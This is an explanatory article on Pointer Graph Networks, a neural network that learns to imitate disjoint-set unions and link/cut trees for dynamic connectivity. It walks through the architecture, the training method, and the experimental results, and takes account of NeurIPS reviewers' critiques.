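# Pointer Graph Networks: teaching a neural network to imitate data structures

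## Why let a network choose its own graph, and the two data structures it copies

A pointer graph network (PGN) is a neural network in which each input item points to one other item, or to itself, and can switch that pointer as new operations arrive. The pointers form a graph, and the network passes information along them. Petar Veličković, Lars Buesing and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, introduced the design in a June 2020 preprint, *Pointer Graph Networks*, and presented it that December as a ten-minute spotlight at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

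The network learns to imitate two classical data structures, disjoint-set unions and link/cut trees. Both track which points can reach each other as the links between them change. Computer scientists have had fast, exact solutions to this problem for decades, and the paper aims to teach neural networks the ideas behind those solutions rather than improve on them. A network might first learn a known algorithm and then, with new input and output layers, take on a task that needs similar reasoning.

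### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and of links between some pairs of them: atoms and chemical bonds, people and friendships, junctions and roads. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a vector of numbers for each node and updates these vectors by message passing. In one round, each node gathers a message from every neighbour, pools the messages into one vector, and combines the result with its own vector. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of the field, gives the general form:

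$$h_u = \phi\Big(x_u,\ \bigoplus_{v \in N(u)} \psi(x_u, x_v)\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is the current vector of node $u$ and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. A small neural network $\psi$ produces the messages, $\bigoplus$ pools them (by sum, average or maximum, for example), and a second small network $\phi$ produces the new vector $h_u$. The pooling ignores order, so renumbering the nodes doesn't change the result. All nodes share the same $\psi$ and $\phi$, so a GNN trained on 20 nodes also runs on 100.

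The links determine where information can go. In a chain a–b–c–d, information from b reaches a in one round, and information from d takes three. If no path joins two nodes, information never passes between them, however many rounds are run. Choosing the graph is therefore part of designing the model, even when the designer treats the graph as given.

### The case for a learned graph

Choosing a graph for a molecule is easy because the bonds serve as edges, but for other data the choice is closer to a guess. Models that read computer programs, for instance, usually start from a graph produced by a parser, and *Learning Spectral Representations of Code through Latent Graph Learning* (2026) points out that a given graph may be a poor representation for the task.

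Even in a correct graph, messages may have too far to travel. Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp (2025), in *Gumbel-MPNN*, tested this on binary trees, where the network had to report at the root how many leaves carried a 1. With two rounds of message passing along the tree's own links, a standard GNN scored 14.29% because the leaves were too far from the root. A two-round network that could add links scored 100%, as did a standard GNN with four rounds.

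A designer who has no graph to give the network has two easy defaults. One is to use no links, which gives a model known as Deep Sets that processes each node alone and pools the results at the end. The other is to link every node to every other and let the network learn which links matter. This works well for small inputs, and the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a GNN of this sort. But the number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes. Twenty nodes have 190 possible links and 100 nodes have 4,950, compared with 20 and 100 pointers if each node has one.

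Full linking also gives nodes less distinct information. If a message depends only on its sender, every node in a fully linked graph receives the same messages and computes the same pooled vector. The fully linked network that Veličković and colleagues use for comparison comes close to this case. It computes messages with a single linear layer and pools them by taking the maximum of each component, so the senders make the same contribution to every node's pooled vector.

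The 2020 paper describes the problem as oversmoothing, the tendency of node vectors to grow alike over repeated rounds. Later work has cast more doubt on that diagnosis than on the worry behind it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, show that some GNNs never oversmooth, and that doubling a weight matrix can reverse the trend on a common measure without changing accuracy. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, find that oversmoothing and accuracy are mostly uncorrelated on standard benchmarks. But both papers mainly study many rounds on a graph that comes with the data, and their findings may not apply to a fully linked graph, which mixes information from every node in a single round.

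Later work on attention, where a node weights its neighbours' messages instead of treating them alike, gives firmer support for the worry. A function called softmax produces the weights by turning scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the scores stay within a gap $\delta$ of each other, then at the usual setting no weight among $n$ items can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, they measured an average gap of 5.69 on an input of about 4,000 tokens. At that gap, no single item can get more than about 7% of the weight. Some parts of the model had gaps of up to 14.78, wide enough for sharp weights at this length, but for any fixed gap, a long enough input will dilute the weights. A pointer avoids the dilution because it selects exactly one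 target however many candidates there are, but if it selects the wrong one, it delivers nothing from the right node.

A network can search for the best graph by scoring each possible link separately and improving the scores by gradient descent, the usual way of training. Trying graphs one at a time would be impractical. On 20 nodes there are $2^{190}$ possible undirected graphs, about $10^{57}$. If each node instead picks one target, itself included, there are $20^{20}$ possibilities, about $10^{26}$. For 100 nodes the figures are roughly $10^{1490}$ and $10^{200}$. Gradient descent avoids this enumeration, but it needs a signal that indicates which scores to raise.

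The final answer is a weak signal for this purpose. If the network reports that two nodes are unconnected when a path joins them, a link may have been missing, or the links may have been fine and the messages failed to carry the relevant information. Veličković and colleagues argue that an error in the answer does not distinguish these cases, so they train the links directly, teaching the network to match its pointers to those of a classical data structure after every operation.

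Most work on latent graphs (graphs that a network infers for itself) learns the links from the final task instead of from such targets. The overview *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) lists versions for classification, clustering, and social and biological systems. The method of Hoffmann and colleagues is typical. It gives each candidate link a probability, samples a graph, runs a GNN on it, and uses the classification error to adjust both the GNN and the probabilities. Sampling a link is a yes-or-no event with no useful gradient, so the method substitutes a smooth approximation. It also has to shortlist candidate links beforehand, because scoring all pairs takes too much computation on large graphs. The method scored best on 7 of 12 benchmark datasets, often by a small margin.

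*GraIP* (2026), a benchmark for recovering hidden graphs from data, shows how this can go wrong. In one test, methods must reconstruct a graph from measurements at 30 nodes without seeing the true graph during training. A method that commits to definite links reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.94 on sparse random graphs, but its score fell to 0.52 when the expected number of links per node rose from 2 to 4. NoTears, which uses continuous link weights during training, scored 0.985 and 1.00 on the same graphs, so the data contained enough information to recover them. The paper attributes the first method's difficulty partly to the rough gradient estimates that discrete links require. It also notes that as graphs grow, more of them fit the same observations.

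Learning from the task alone also tends to produce dense graphs. *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined two such methods on Cora, a citation graph with 2,708 papers and 5,278 links. The methods were most accurate after adding 36 and 28 times the original number of links. The larger figure is about 190,000 new links, or 70 per paper. Many of these links are redundant because the methods connect each node to neighbours that closely resemble one another. Classifying papers is very different from tracking connectivity, so there is no reason to expect one pointer per node to be enough for both. It is enough for connectivity because computer scientists have already found data structures that need only one pointer per node.

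Supervising the links directly requires a known data structure that solves the problem and fits the one-pointer format. This rules out most of the tasks for which people want learned graphs.

### Dynamic connectivity and disjoint-set unions

The task is dynamic connectivity, which starts with a fixed set of nodes and no edges. Edges are then added, and in the harder version also removed, one at a time. Each step requires determining whether a path joins two given nodes. Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, runs this check on every edge it considers, because an edge between two nodes that are already connected would only close a loop.

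If edges never disappear, it is enough to record which group each node is in, since two nodes are connected exactly when they are in the same group. Adding an edge between two groups merges them. The standard data structure for this is the disjoint-set union (DSU), also called union-find. *Simplified and Verified* (Stevens and Ghidini, 2025) describes each group as a tree in which every node stores a pointer to its parent. The node at the top, the root, points to itself and represents the group. The operation find(u) follows pointers from u to the root. The operation union(u, v) finds both roots and, if they differ, makes one point to the other.

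Two refinements keep the trees shallow. The first is path compression: after find(u) reaches the root, every node on the way gets a new pointer straight to the root. The second is a rule for which root stays on top when two trees merge. In the PGN paper, every node gets a random priority between 0 and 1 at the start, and the root with the higher priority stays on top. Goel, Khanna and colleagues (2014), in *Disjoint set union with randomized linking*, proved that this random linking is asymptotically as efficient as the classical rule, which compares a measure of the trees' height. With both refinements, the average time per operation over a long sequence, known as the amortised time, is nearly constant.

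The PGN paper combines the question and the update into one operation, query-union(u, v), which checks whether u and v are connected and merges their groups if they are not. Take five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, with priorities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Operation | Connected beforehand? | Node 1 points to | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
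| query-union(1, 2) | no | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| query-union(2, 3) | no | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| query-union(3, 4) | no | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| query-union(1, 4) | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| query-union(2, 5) | no | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The first three operations build the chain 1→2→3→4. This is an unlucky case, because the priorities happen to rise in the order of the merges. In query-union(1, 4), find(1) climbs three links to reach node 4, which is its own root, so the two nodes are already connected and nothing merges. The climb still leaves its mark. Nodes 1 and 2 now point directly to 4, as node 3 already did, and the next search from node 1 takes one step instead of three. In the last row, node 4 loses to node 5 on priority and hands over the top position. (The paper's pseudocode returns 0 for "already connected" and 1 for a merge, while its appendix describes the same training target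 as whether the two nodes are in one set.)

These pointers help a GNN because it can check whether two nodes are in the same group by following their pointers and seeing whether they meet. Otherwise, its vectors must summarise every merge so far. Work by Pǎtraşcu and Thorup (2011) suggests that roots are close to unavoidable here. They showed that if a data structure spends too little time on each new edge to find the roots of the two groups, the time for a query jumps to nearly the number of nodes.

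### Link/cut trees

A DSU cannot undo a merge. In the example, node 1 ends up pointing to node 4 although nobody added an edge between them, and the pointers no longer show that the connection ran through 2 and 3. If the edge between 2 and 3 were removed, you could not tell from the pointers which nodes to separate.

Link/cut trees (LCTs) handle edge removals, provided that the graph is always a forest (a collection of separate trees, with no loops). Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan introduced them in the early 1980s in *A data structure for dynamic trees*, with network flow problems as the main application. MIT lecture notes define the basic operations as link, which joins two trees by an edge; cut, which removes the edge between a node and its parent; and find-root, which returns the root of a node's tree. Two nodes are connected if they have the same root.

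The PGN paper again uses a combined operation, query-toggle(u, v):

1. Re-root the tree that contains u, so that u is at the top. The random priorities decide which of the two nodes plays this part.
2. Check whether u and v are connected. This is the answer that the network must predict.
3. If they are not connected, add an edge between them. If they are, cut v from its parent.

The cut removes the last edge on the path from u to v, even when no edge joins u and v directly. In a chain of nodes 1 to 7 with node 1 at the top, query-toggle(1, 7) removes the edge between 6 and 7.

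Storing a plain parent pointer for every node of the forest would also give correct answers, but searches along long chains would be slow, so an LCT stores the forest in a different shape. Each node has at most one preferred child, the one on the route most recently used to reach the root, and these choices divide every tree into preferred paths. The LCT keeps each path in a binary search tree sorted by depth in the original tree, with shallower nodes to the left of deeper ones. The top node of each search tree points to the forest node just above its path, so every node has exactly one parent pointer, as a PGN requires.

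Whenever an operation touches a node, the LCT moves that node to the top of its search tree through a series of rotations, each of which lifts a node above its parent and rehangs the branches around it. Suppose the chain 1 to 7 is a single preferred path in a balanced search tree with node 4 at the top. A call to find-root(7) brings node 7 to the top, follows left branches down to node 1, and then brings node 1 to the top as well, to keep later searches cheap:

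| Stage | Node 1 points to | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Node 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Node 7 at the top | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Node 1 at the top | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Six of the seven pointers have changed, but the forest has not. The pointers don't follow the forest's edges either. At the end, node 2 points to node 6, which is four steps away along the chain. A full query-toggle goes through several such rearrangements, which keep the amortised time of every operation logarithmic in the number of nodes.

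The pointers of an LCT also leave out part of its state. In a DSU, the pointers and priorities determine what the next operation will do. In an LCT, the next operation also depends on whether a node is to the left or right of its parent, and whether its pointer stays within a path or leads to another one. The LCT records re-rooting as a flag that means "swap left and right below here" and makes the swaps later, as it reaches the nodes concerned, without changing any parent pointers. A PGN is trained to predict the query answers, the parent pointers and which nodes each operation modifies. Its training targets don't include the left and right positions, the pointer types or the flags, so the network has to keep track of these in its node vectors.

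## How the network sets, keeps and follows its pointers

A PGN keeps a vector and a pointer for each node and carries both from one operation to the next. In the paper's experiments, each vector is 32 numbers long. At the start, every vector is zero and every node points to itself. For each operation, the network uses the old pointers to update the vectors, then uses the new vectors to update the pointers.

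### One operation, step by step

The input for operation $t$ is a description $e_i^{(t)}$ of each node $i$. For both data structures, Veličković and colleagues use two numbers per node: its random priority, and a flag that is 1 for the two nodes in the operation and 0 for all others. An encoder $f$ combines this description with the node's vector from the previous operation:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(e_i^{(t)},\ h_i^{(t-1)}\big)$$

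One round of message passing follows. The matrix $\Pi^{(t-1)}$ holds the links as they stood after the previous operation, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere:

$$h_i^{(t)} = U\Big(z_i^{(t)},\ \max_{j:\ \Pi_{ji}^{(t-1)}=1} M\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

$M$ computes a message from each neighbour $j$, the maximum keeps the largest value in each position, and $U$ combines the result with the node's own $z_i^{(t)}$. A sum would grow with the number of neighbours, which is a problem for a DSU because most of a large group may point to a single root. In *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks*, Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021) recommend the maximum for learning algorithms in general. It is more stable on larger inputs and suits steps such as picking the best neighbour. However, a maximum can't count, because the result is the same whether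 one neighbour or two send the same value.

The network then answers the query, using a decoder $g$ that receives only the maximum over all nodes:

$$y^{(t)} = g\Big(\max_i z_i^{(t)},\ \max_i h_i^{(t)}\Big)$$

The new pointers don't exist yet when the network computes its answer, so the answer depends on the links from before the operation. The task requires this, since the query is whether the two nodes were already connected.

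Next comes the mask, which determines whose pointers can change. A masking network $\psi$ produces a number between 0 and 1 for each node, and the network rounds it with a threshold of 0.5:

$$\mu_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \psi\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A mask of 1 keeps the old pointer, and a mask of 0 lets the network rewrite it. (A table in the paper's appendix describes the mask as whether the operation visits the node, which suggests the opposite. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed the mismatch, and the pointer formula below confirms that 1 means keep.) The network uses a mask because efficient data structures change only a few nodes at a time. The mask protects only pointers, and the network still overwrites every node's vector at every operation. Strathmann, Barekatain and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Message Passing*, point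 out that this overwriting forces a network to fit everything it will need from the past into its latest vectors. Their design keeps copies of old vectors.

To choose new pointers, the network uses attention. Two learned matrices turn each node's vector into a query $W_q h_i$ and a key $W_k h_i$. The score for a pointer from $i$ to $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

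$$\alpha_{ij}^{(t)} = \frac{\exp\big(\langle W_q h_i^{(t)},\, W_k h_j^{(t)}\rangle\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \exp\big(\langle W_q h_i^{(t)},\, W_k h_\ell^{(t)}\rangle\big)}$$

A node with mask 0 points to whichever node has the largest weight, possibly itself. Written as a matrix, with $\tilde\Pi_{ij} = 1$ when $i$ points to $j$, the rule is

$$\tilde\Pi_{ij}^{(t)} = \mu_i^{(t)}\,\tilde\Pi_{ij}^{(t-1)} + \big(1-\mu_i^{(t)}\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,j = \arg\max_{\ell}\, \alpha_{i\ell}^{(t)}\big]$$

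where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Attention compares all pairs of nodes, including pairs with no path between them. Without that, the network could never merge two groups.

Finally, the network makes the links two-way for the next round of messages. Nodes $i$ and $j$ become neighbours if either points to the other:

$$\Pi_{ij}^{(t)} = \tilde\Pi_{ij}^{(t)} \lor \tilde\Pi_{ji}^{(t)}$$

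The network keeps the one-way pointers in memory as the record of which node points to which. Two NeurIPS reviewers questioned the two-way links, because a search in a DSU only moves from child to parent. The authors replied that the extra links help the network cope with mistaken pointers while keeping the graph sparse. Losing the direction should do little harm in a DSU, where a parent always has a higher priority than its child and the priorities are part of the input. In a link/cut tree (LCT), priorities don't reveal which node is the parent, so the objection is stronger there.

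Every component is a single linear layer, apart from simple fixed functions such as setting negative values to zero. With 32 numbers per vector, the network has roughly 7,500 weights.

### The step on five nodes

Take the five-node example again, at query-union(1, 4). The earlier merges have built the chain 1→2→3→4, and node 5 is on its own. If the network copies the DSU exactly, the operation looks like this:

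| Node | Priority, flag | Old pointer | Neighbours before | Mask | New pointer | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0 | 3 | 1, 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0 | 4 | 2, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4, 1 | 4 | 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The new pointers turn the chain into a star around node 4.

Nodes 3 and 4 have mask 0 although their pointers don't change. In a DSU, the correct mask is 0 for every node on the paths from the two named nodes to their roots, whether or not its pointer changes. The network therefore has to choose 3→4 and 4→4 again, and could get either wrong. There is no such risk for node 5, because the network keeps its existing pointer. If an operation touches four nodes in a group of 100, the mask lets the network skip 96 such choices.

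Some wrong pointers do more damage than others. Suppose node 1 points to node 3 instead of node 4, and all other pointers are correct. Node 1 still leads to the root through node 3, so the groups are right, but the tree is one level deeper than it should be. If node 1 points to node 5 instead, it joins node 5's group, and the groups become {2, 3, 4} and {1, 5}. Later queries about node 1 may then get wrong answers. A mistake at the root is worse. If node 4 pointed to node 5, all five nodes would end up in one group.

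A wrong mask can also be harmless. If node 1 had mask 1, it would keep its pointer to node 2, which now points directly to the root, node 4. The same kind of error at node 4 would be serious in the example's next operation, query-union(2, 5). Node 4 has to stop being a root and point to node 5, and if the mask prevented this, the merge would not appear in the pointers.

### Training

Training reduces the errors in the query answer, the pointers and the masks together. The pointer error for node $i$ is the cross-entropy $-\log \alpha_{ij}$, where $j$ is the node that $i$ points to in the real data structure. In the example, node 1 should point to node 4. The error is 0.69 if the attention gives node 4 a weight of 0.5, and 0.11 if the weight is 0.9. The mask error is also a cross-entropy, but over two options.

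With 20 nodes, each operation comes with 20 correct pointers, 20 correct masks and one correct answer. A sequence of 30 operations therefore has 1,230 training targets, of which only 30 are answers to queries.

Thresholding and picking the largest weight are hard choices, so they have no useful gradient, just as the sampled links in other methods have none. Veličković and colleagues therefore train the soft values (the attention weights and the output of $\psi$) directly against the correct ones. They also use teacher forcing, which means that during training the network continues from the data structure's true masks and pointers instead of its own. The hard choices then have no effect on later steps, so no gradient needs to pass through them.

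Gradients can still flow through the node vectors, because $h_i^{(t)}$ feeds into $z_i^{(t+1)}$, then into $h_i^{(t+1)}$, and so on, with no hard choice in between. An error at operation 30 can therefore change how the network encodes operation 1. The query error also influences the pointers, but only through the vectors and weights that both tasks share, because under teacher forcing the network never uses its own pointers to answer a training query.

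Long gradient paths can also cause problems, at least on a related task. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a different network to carry out breadth-first search, and 6 of 23 runs matched every intermediate training target yet failed on deep, dense graphs. Cutting the gradient between steps prevented all six failures but did not work reliably in variants of the network.

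At test time the network no longer receives the correct masks and pointers. It starts with every node pointing to itself and relies on its own predictions for the whole sequence, which is 150 operations long in the largest standard tests. A wrong pointer changes which messages a node receives, which changes the node's vector and may cause further errors. The network never had to recover from such errors during training.

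Later work offers mixed evidence on how much it matters to train with teacher forcing and test without it. Strathmann and colleagues also did this, and their network predicted its masks almost perfectly on inputs about twice the training size. But the links between nodes followed a fixed rule, so the network had no pointers to predict. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022), which covers thirty classical algorithms, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues dropped teacher forcing so that training would resemble testing. When they put it back, accuracy fell sharply on sorting and on Kruskal's algorithm, which depends on connectivity checks, but rose on a simple string search.

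Dropping teacher forcing brings back the problem of hard choices. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with it by passing the soft weights on to the next step. Their network already links every pair of nodes, so this didn't make it any less sparse. In a PGN, soft pointers would give every pair of nodes some weight and remove the sparsity that is the main advantage of having pointers.

### What it costs to run

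Message passing over the pointers takes at most $2n$ messages per round for $n$ nodes. Choosing the pointers takes much more computation because attention scores every pair, which requires 400 dot products per operation for 20 nodes and 10,000 for 100. Every pair must be scored during training, because the softmax divides by a sum over all nodes. The computation per training step therefore grows as fast as in a fully linked GNN.

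At test time, only the best target for each node matters, and softmax doesn't change which score is highest. Veličković and colleagues therefore propose replacing the full comparison with a nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the key closest to a query without checking every key. The closest key has the highest dot product only if all keys are equally long, but adding one coordinate to each vector removes this restriction. Nodes with mask 1 need no lookup.

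This would still leave the network far slower than the data structure it imitates. The network updates every vector at every operation, so the work grows at least in proportion to $n$, while a DSU's amortised time per operation is nearly constant. The keys also change with each operation, so any index built to speed up the lookup would need rebuilding. The quadratic complexity is a minor concern for problems of about 100 nodes, and one NeurIPS reviewer found it acceptable at that size.

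### Is one round of messages enough?

A DSU follows pointers until it reaches the root, but a PGN runs only one round of messages per operation. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Veličković and colleagues how one round could be enough in principle, since copying the search should take as many rounds as the tree is deep. They agreed that more rounds may be needed in theory. In their experiments one was sufficient, and adding layers to the message-passing step brought no significant gain.

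Path compression explains part of this. In a star, every node is one link from its root, so a single round brings each of the two named nodes a message from its root. The vectors also keep information from earlier operations, so a message can travel one link per operation instead of all at once.

In the five-node chain, a trace of node 1 can reach node 2 during the second operation, node 3 during the third and node 4 during the fourth, which is query-union(1, 4). It reaches node 4 just in time to help with the answer. When the network sets node 1's new pointer, node 1's vector contains traces of nodes 2 and 3 but none of node 4, because nodes 3 and 4 only became neighbours at the end of the third operation. The vector would be identical if the third operation had merged node 3 with node 5 instead.

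The network can still set the pointer correctly, because attention compares node 1's query with every key, and node 4's key can reflect both its flag and the messages it has received from node 3. The network has to find the target by matching vectors, whereas the DSU follows the chain. If the network relied on messages alone, the highest-priority node it could find for node 1 would be node 3, which leads to the harmless error described above.

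LCTs are harder in both respects. They have no path compression to keep every node close to the root, and one query-toggle can involve many rotations, each depending on the one before. The network has to produce the final arrangement directly, after one round of messages. In their reply to the reviewer, the authors expected harder tasks, especially those without compression, to need a number of rounds that varies, for example with the number of nodes.

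## What the experiments and the learned pointers show

For each task, Veličković and colleagues trained the models on 70 generated sequences of 30 operations on 20 nodes. They tested them on 35 sequences of that size and 35 at each of two larger sizes, 50 nodes with 75 operations and 100 nodes with 150. For every operation, they picked two nodes at random and ran the real data structure to get the correct answer, pointers and masks. They trained each model from five random seeds and kept the version from each run that answered best on 35 extra sequences of the training size.

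The main comparison covers six models, which differ in their links and in their training targets:

| Model | Links between nodes | Training targets |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | none | answers |
| GNN | every pair | answers |
| PGN-NM ("no masks") | its own pointers, all rewritten at every operation | answers, pointers |
| PGN | its own pointers, protected by masks | answers, pointers, masks |
| PGN-Ptrs | frozen pointers from a trained PGN | answers |
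| Oracle-Ptrs | the data structure's true pointers | answers |

The last two are diagnostic. PGN-Ptrs is a new GNN trained to answer queries over the frozen pointers of an already trained PGN. Oracle-Ptrs shows how well a GNN can answer when every pointer is correct.

### Scores on larger inputs

The score is F1 on the yes-or-no answers. Pointers and masks don't count towards it. These are the means over the five seeds, with their spread:

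| Test | GNN | Deep Sets | PGN-NM | PGN | PGN-Ptrs | Oracle-Ptrs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSU, 20 nodes | 0.892 ± .007 | 0.870 ± .029 | 0.910 ± .011 | 0.895 ± .006 | 0.902 ± .010 | 0.944 ± .006 |
| DSU, 50 nodes | 0.851 ± .048 | 0.720 ± .132 | 0.628 ± .071 | 0.887 ± .008 | 0.902 ± .008 | 0.964 ± .007 |
| DSU, 100 nodes | 0.733 ± .114 | 0.547 ± .217 | 0.499 ± .096 | 0.866 ± .011 | 0.889 ± .007 | 0.968 ± .013 |
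| LCT, 20 nodes | 0.558 ± .044 | 0.515 ± .080 | 0.524 ± .063 | 0.651 ± .017 | 0.630 ± .022 | 0.776 ± .011 |
| LCT, 50 nodes | 0.510 ± .079 | 0.488 ± .074 | 0.367 ± .018 | 0.624 ± .016 | 0.603 ± .036 | 0.744 ± .026 |
| LCT, 100 nodes | 0.401 ± .123 | 0.441 ± .068 | 0.353 ± .029 | 0.616 ± .009 | 0.546 ± .110 | 0.636 ± .065 |

On the disjoint-set union (DSU), the PGN and the GNN perform about equally at the training size of 20 nodes, scoring 0.895 and 0.892. At 100 nodes, the PGN scores 0.866 and the GNN 0.733. The pointers therefore help the network generalize to larger inputs, but don't help it learn the task at 20 nodes. They also make the results more consistent between seeds. At 100 nodes, the PGN's scores vary by 0.011, compared with 0.114 for the GNN.

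The link/cut tree (LCT) is much harder for every model. Among the models that receive no ready-made pointers, the PGN scores highest at all three sizes, but its F1 score of 0.616 at 100 nodes is far below that of a working data structure. If its precision and recall were equal, 38% of its "connected" answers would be wrong, and it would miss 38% of the real connections.

A model that learned nothing could still give every query the same answer, which provides a baseline for the F1 scores. In a random DSU sequence of 150 operations on 100 nodes, random graph theory implies that about 37% of the queries concern nodes that are already connected. Always answering "connected" would score about 0.54 if F1 treats "connected" as the positive answer. If "not connected" is the positive answer, always giving that answer would score about 0.77, which is more than the GNN achieved. The paper's pseudocode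 and appendix differ on which answer is positive, but the PGN scores higher than both baselines.

For the LCT, the pseudocode makes "connected" the positive answer. A forest on 100 nodes has at most 99 edges, so at least 26 of the 150 operations must involve a connected pair and cut an edge. The share of connected pairs can't exceed the DSU's 37% on the same sequence, because cutting edges never connects nodes. Always answering "connected" would therefore score between 0.30 and 0.54. The GNN (0.401) and Deep Sets (0.441) fall inside that range, so they may have learned very little. The PGN scores above it, but not by much.

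Even 0.866 would be too low for most uses of a DSU. In Kruskal's algorithm, a single wrong answer either leaves out an edge the solution needs or adds one that closes a loop. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter standard, exact learning, which requires a learned rule to be right on every valid input. It derives conditions under which GNNs can meet this standard in the limit of infinite width.

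Wrong pointers are only part of the problem on the LCT. Oracle-Ptrs, a GNN given perfect pointers, scores 0.968 on the DSU at 100 nodes but only 0.636 on the LCT. The PGN trails Oracle-Ptrs on the LCT by 0.125 at 20 nodes and by 0.020 at 100. The paper presents this narrowing as a strength of the PGN, but most of it comes from the drop in Oracle-Ptrs, which loses 0.140 over that range while the PGN loses 0.035.

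PGN-NM has the best DSU score of any model except Oracle-Ptrs at 20 nodes, but one of the worst at 100. Without masks, the model can overwrite a correct pointer at any later step. By 100 nodes, PGN-NM does worse on both tasks than the GNN, which links every node to every other, so bad pointers can evidently be worse than linking all the nodes.

All of these scores come from random node pairs, which can hide a model's use of a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained small Transformers to work out which nodes are connected in random 20-node graphs. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate ten-node chains. The researchers trace such failures to a rule of thumb that treats two nodes as connected if both have many links.

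A similar rule could work in the PGN tests. They use 1.5 operations per node at every size, so each node takes part in three operations on average, whether there are 20 nodes or 100. A rule based on how often a node has come up would therefore carry over to the larger tests without using paths. It probably doesn't explain the PGN's whole lead, since the GNN and Deep Sets could have learned the same rule and their scores still fell. Scores on chains or other structured inputs would test this explanation better than scores on more random sequences.

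### Did the PGN win because it had more supervision?

The PGN has 1,230 targets per training sequence, and only 30 of them are answers. The GNN and Deep Sets learn from the answers alone. One NeurIPS reviewer argued that the comparison was therefore "not entirely fair", and that if the contribution was the extra supervision, the paper should say so more clearly. Another asked how the model would do without pointer targets.

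The authors responded with four more models, and reported their scores on the largest LCT test:

| Model | Links between nodes | Training targets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | every pair | answers | 0.401 ± .123 |
| DGM | its own pointers | answers, used as a reward for good pointers | 0.524 ± .104 |
| SupGNN | every pair | answers, pointers, masks | 0.541 ± .059 |
| PGN-MO ("masks only") | its own pointers | answers, masks | 0.558 ± .022 |
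| PGN-Asym | its own pointers, one-way | answers, pointers, masks | 0.561 ± .035 |
| PGN | its own pointers, two-way | answers, pointers, masks | 0.616 ± .009 |

SupGNN is the fairest comparison. It has to predict the same pointers and masks as the PGN but never uses them, and its messages still travel between all pairs of nodes. It scores 0.140 higher than the plain GNN, while the PGN scores 0.215 higher. Extra supervision alone thus recovers about two thirds of the PGN's gain, so the reviewer was largely right about where the improvement came from. Using the pointers adds the remaining 0.075, a little more than the spread of SupGNN's own results.

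However, PGN-MO, which uses pointers without any pointer targets, recovers 73% of the gain. Together with SupGNN's two thirds, that is more than the whole gain, so the benefits of pointer targets and sparse links must partly overlap. A network that has good targets gains less from the sparse links, and vice versa.

PGN-MO, which has masks but no pointer targets, scores 0.558, against 0.353 on the same test for PGN-NM, which has pointer targets but no masks. Learning which pointers to leave unchanged therefore seems to matter more than learning where the others should go. The method still needs a known algorithm, because the mask targets also come from running the link/cut tree. But a designer might know which items an event affects without knowing the right data structure, and could then supply masks by hand.

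The differentiable graph module (DGM) comes closest to learning structure with no guidance. It rewards pointers that lead to correct answers. Its mean score is well above the GNN's, but its results vary by 0.104 between runs, so five runs are too few to say how much it helps. At a reviewer's suggestion, the authors also tried a network that applies attention to all pairs of nodes. They reported that it seemed to do better than the GNN and Deep Sets on the DSU but made no progress on the LCT.

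Making the pointers one-way lowers the score by 0.055. This drop fits the authors' view that two-way links make up for wrong pointers, but it would fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that two-way links help by giving each node more neighbours to receive messages from.

The paper gives these figures for only one test set and says that results on the others are similar. The DSU figures would be useful to see, because the PGN's absolute scores are much better on that task and the case for learned pointers depends more on it.

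### How accurate are the learned pointers?

The PGN's pointers often differ from those of the data structure it imitates:

| Accuracy of | DSU, 20 nodes | DSU, 50 | DSU, 100 | LCT, 20 nodes | LCT, 50 | LCT, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN pointers | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| PGN-NM pointers | 80.3% | 32.9% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| PGN masks | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 91.1% |

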